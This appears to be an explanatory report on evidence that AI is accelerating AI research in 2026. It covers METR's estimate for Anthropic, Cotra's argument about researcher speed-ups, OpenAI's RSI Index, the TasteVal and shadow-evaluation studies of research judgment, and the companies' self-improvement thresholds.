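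METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It based the published estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

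The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that with only the public models, one can still argue that ability jumped once without a lasting change of pace. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make that much harder to argue.

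AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, a broader claim than METR's finding. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it may not carry over to more complicated work.

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On that estimate, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, AI added 80% of the old pace and everything else added 20%. METR thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when progress began to speed up. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

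Changes in training methods are harder to rule out. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures of AI capability around the time developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. That speedup came before the period METR studied, so it does not explain the recent doubling. But it shows that progress can speed up because people find a better way to train models, even if AI does no more of the research.

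Outsiders can't check how METR reached the 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say where they depended on redacted material. The assessment also says that much of the redacted material had more than one plausible interpretation.

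Anthropic's estimates are consistent with METR's, though they come from the same company's data. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures.

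### What a doubling implies about the researchers

If the models really are improving twice as fast because of AI, the researchers must have sped up by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much. Cotra now works at METR, but she did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She argues as follows:

1. Better models come from better algorithms and from more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty about the doubling and about AI's part in it, she uses a range of two to three times.
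2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up needed to keep up the new pace grows over time. Her rough guess for late 2026 is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from the company's internal models, which is close to Cotra's figure. But the doubts about the earlier staff survey apply to these reports too, so the agreement may be partly coincidence.

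The second step assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. If it were 0.5, extra labour alone could have at most doubled the pace, which is less than Cotra's range requires. METR's finding is therefore some evidence against the most severe compute bottleneck, unless Anthropic also greatly increased its supply of chips for experiments. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

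Cotra thinks a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year. One doubling is not enough to establish this compounding. Progress could stay at twice the old pace, or slow down again as ideas get harder to find. But the result counts against those who expected AI to have little effect so soon. Mowshowitz mentions that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known AI forecaster, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

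### OpenAI's account

OpenAI has published less that outsiders can use. In July 2026 it announced that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. Post-training is the training that follows pretraining. Kathy Shi, an OpenAI researcher quoted in The Decoder, said a team of senior researchers might previously have done this job. OpenAI said the model had saved its researchers several weeks, but the company's 81-page safety report on GPT-5.6 does not mention the episode.

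OpenAI also built what it calls an RSI Index from tasks based on its own research. The tasks include debugging research systems, speeding up kernels, running machine-learning experiments and improving another model. GPT-5.5 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9%. The gain of 16.2 points is large for one release, but OpenAI has not published the tasks or how much each one counts. The whole gain could therefore come from faster kernels, which AI was already good at, or from better experiments, which would matter more. A score of 100% would also not necessarily mean that a model could do OpenAI's research without people.

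The testing company Vals AI has a separate index with almost the same name, the *Vals RSI Index* (2026). It compares models' research on language models against published results, human work and the work of leading models, which makes scores easier to interpret.

OpenAI's September report on research acceleration includes charts of how much its researchers use coding agents. Willison (2026) writes that work with these agents took off in 2026 at OpenAI, as it did nearly everywhere else. Heavy use suggests researchers find the agents helpful, but it does not measure how much faster the research goes.

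### Two tests of research judgment

For several of the results above, someone had already decided what work to do. Two studies from 2026 tested whether AI can also make good decisions about research, and their findings appear to contradict each other.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models choose good experiments. The model under test proposes an experiment in words, a separate coding agent runs it on one GPU, and the model reads the results and proposes the next. The score is a ratio of computing time. If the best human attempt needs 40 hours of experiments to reach a result and the model needs 20, the model is twice as efficient. The human attempts came from 24 experts who had worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and at least two of them attempted each task.

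Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores had doubled only about every 15 months since 2023, with no acceleration. The recent gain has therefore come more from reaching good results sooner than from improving the final results.

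Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers and asked one or more of each paper's authors to review the results. They call this a shadow evaluation. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data a model receives differ from its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and the reviewers rejected both agent-written papers.

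| | TasteVal | Shadow evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Eight set tasks, such as choosing training data | The questions of two unpublished papers |
| Measure of success | A numerical score on hidden data | Reviews by the original papers' authors |
| Resources | 40 hours of experiments on one GPU, over at most five days | Six days, $3,000 of model use, and GPUs |
| Human standard | The best expert attempt with the same resources | A leading conference's standard for publication |
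| Result for Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 times as efficient as the best expert attempts | 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6 |

The agents in the shadow evaluations were good engineers. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. People stepped in three times, to fix a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

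The agents' judgment was much worse. In the study of personas, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five. In the other study, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". Automated reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as human reviewers did, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

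The tasks and the grading probably explain more of the difference in results than the model version does, although Opus 5.5 is newer than Opus 4.8 and its better result may partly reflect a better model. Opus 4.8 took both tests, and on TasteVal it nearly matched the best expert attempts, though its confidence interval is wide (0.45 to 1.78). When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in different agent software, nearly all the same failures appeared.

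A TasteVal task comes with a clear measure of success, which usually takes less than ten minutes to calculate, whereas a model in a shadow evaluation has to decide what would count as an answer. To test how much this matters, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method from the model on four of their tasks. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, who had been given the scoring method. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, but it is about what one would expect if models depend heavily on a clear target.

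The grading also differs. On TasteVal, a model gets credit for any improvement over a weak starting solution, while a conference paper has to be original and convincing as a whole. The human experts on TasteVal had the same 40 hours of experiments as the models, while the two papers came from months of work on their questions. Their authors also knew that an AI had written the AI versions, and may have preferred their own approach. But such bias is unlikely to explain scores this low, because the agents' own simulated referee never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision.

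TasteVal doesn't require much originality either. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model label 540 of the models' submissions, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. None of the human submissions had one either. The best results came from combining and adapting known methods, so a model could do very well on TasteVal and still be unable to find a new approach.

Both studies found that models drew conclusions from too little evidence. On TasteVal, the strongest human experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for chance variation. In the shadow evaluations, the agents gave up their most promising ideas after tests too small to show whether they worked.

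### What people still do

Anthropic describes the work left to people in much the same terms: choosing which problems matter, deciding which results to trust and recognising a dead end. To try to measure this judgment in daily work, its researchers found 129 moments in real sessions when a person had taken an unhelpful direction. They showed various models only what had happened up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, rated the model's suggestion better than the person's in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and in 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

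These were moments when the person's choice was known to be poor, so the 64% doesn't show that the model has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. In a separate set of 127 moments when the person had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The rise between November and April is more informative than either figure, because each model faced the same situations.

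How much this remaining work holds back progress depends on what AI research mostly consists of. Anthropic argues that new ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, it says, researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which Claude is very good at. Kirgis and colleagues reply that nobody knows how much of the work at leading companies is of this kind and how much depends on open-ended research. METR's finding gives Anthropic's view some support, since Anthropic's models improved faster even though AI's research judgment was still poor in places.

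People also have to review what the models produce, and at Anthropic this has become a bottleneck as the volume of code has grown. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change, and Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. Staff also have far more ideas than they can pursue.

Harder versions of these tests would give better evidence that the loop is closing. Kirgis and colleagues plan to give newer models more research questions. If those models produced a series of papers that expert authors would accept, that would show that agents can handle problems with no clear score. A company could also run the compounding test on an old model and a new one, with no human help. If the new model consistently did better, that would show that models are contributing to their own improvement, which a rising share of AI-written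 code can't show. It would also help if companies reported how many human decisions went into each new model, since that number should fall towards zero as the loop closes.

### The companies' own thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic have both said in advance what level of AI self-improvement should make them take more precautions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, sets two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of this would be a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months.

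OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that none of the three GPT-5.6 models, including Sol, reaches the High threshold in self-improvement. In August OpenAI came to the same conclusion about two updated models. These conclusions can be consistent with OpenAI's claim that Sol did work worthy of senior researchers, despite a slight tension, since one successful job doesn't show what a model adds to every researcher's work.

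According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic's threshold requires that the company observe or expect its models to improve at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is automation rather than more computing power or other resources.

In early November, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had crossed the company's early warning threshold, though METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

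It is unclear from the published data whether Anthropic has reached a factor of two. METR's central estimate is 1.9, with a confidence interval that extends well above and below two. The result also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and by the end of that period Claude was already helping with some of the work. A company can confirm that it has crossed a threshold based on speed only after several months of faster progress, by which time it may have a considerably more capable model. OpenAI can in principle test a model against its High threshold before giving the model to researchers, but then it has to predict how much the model will help them.
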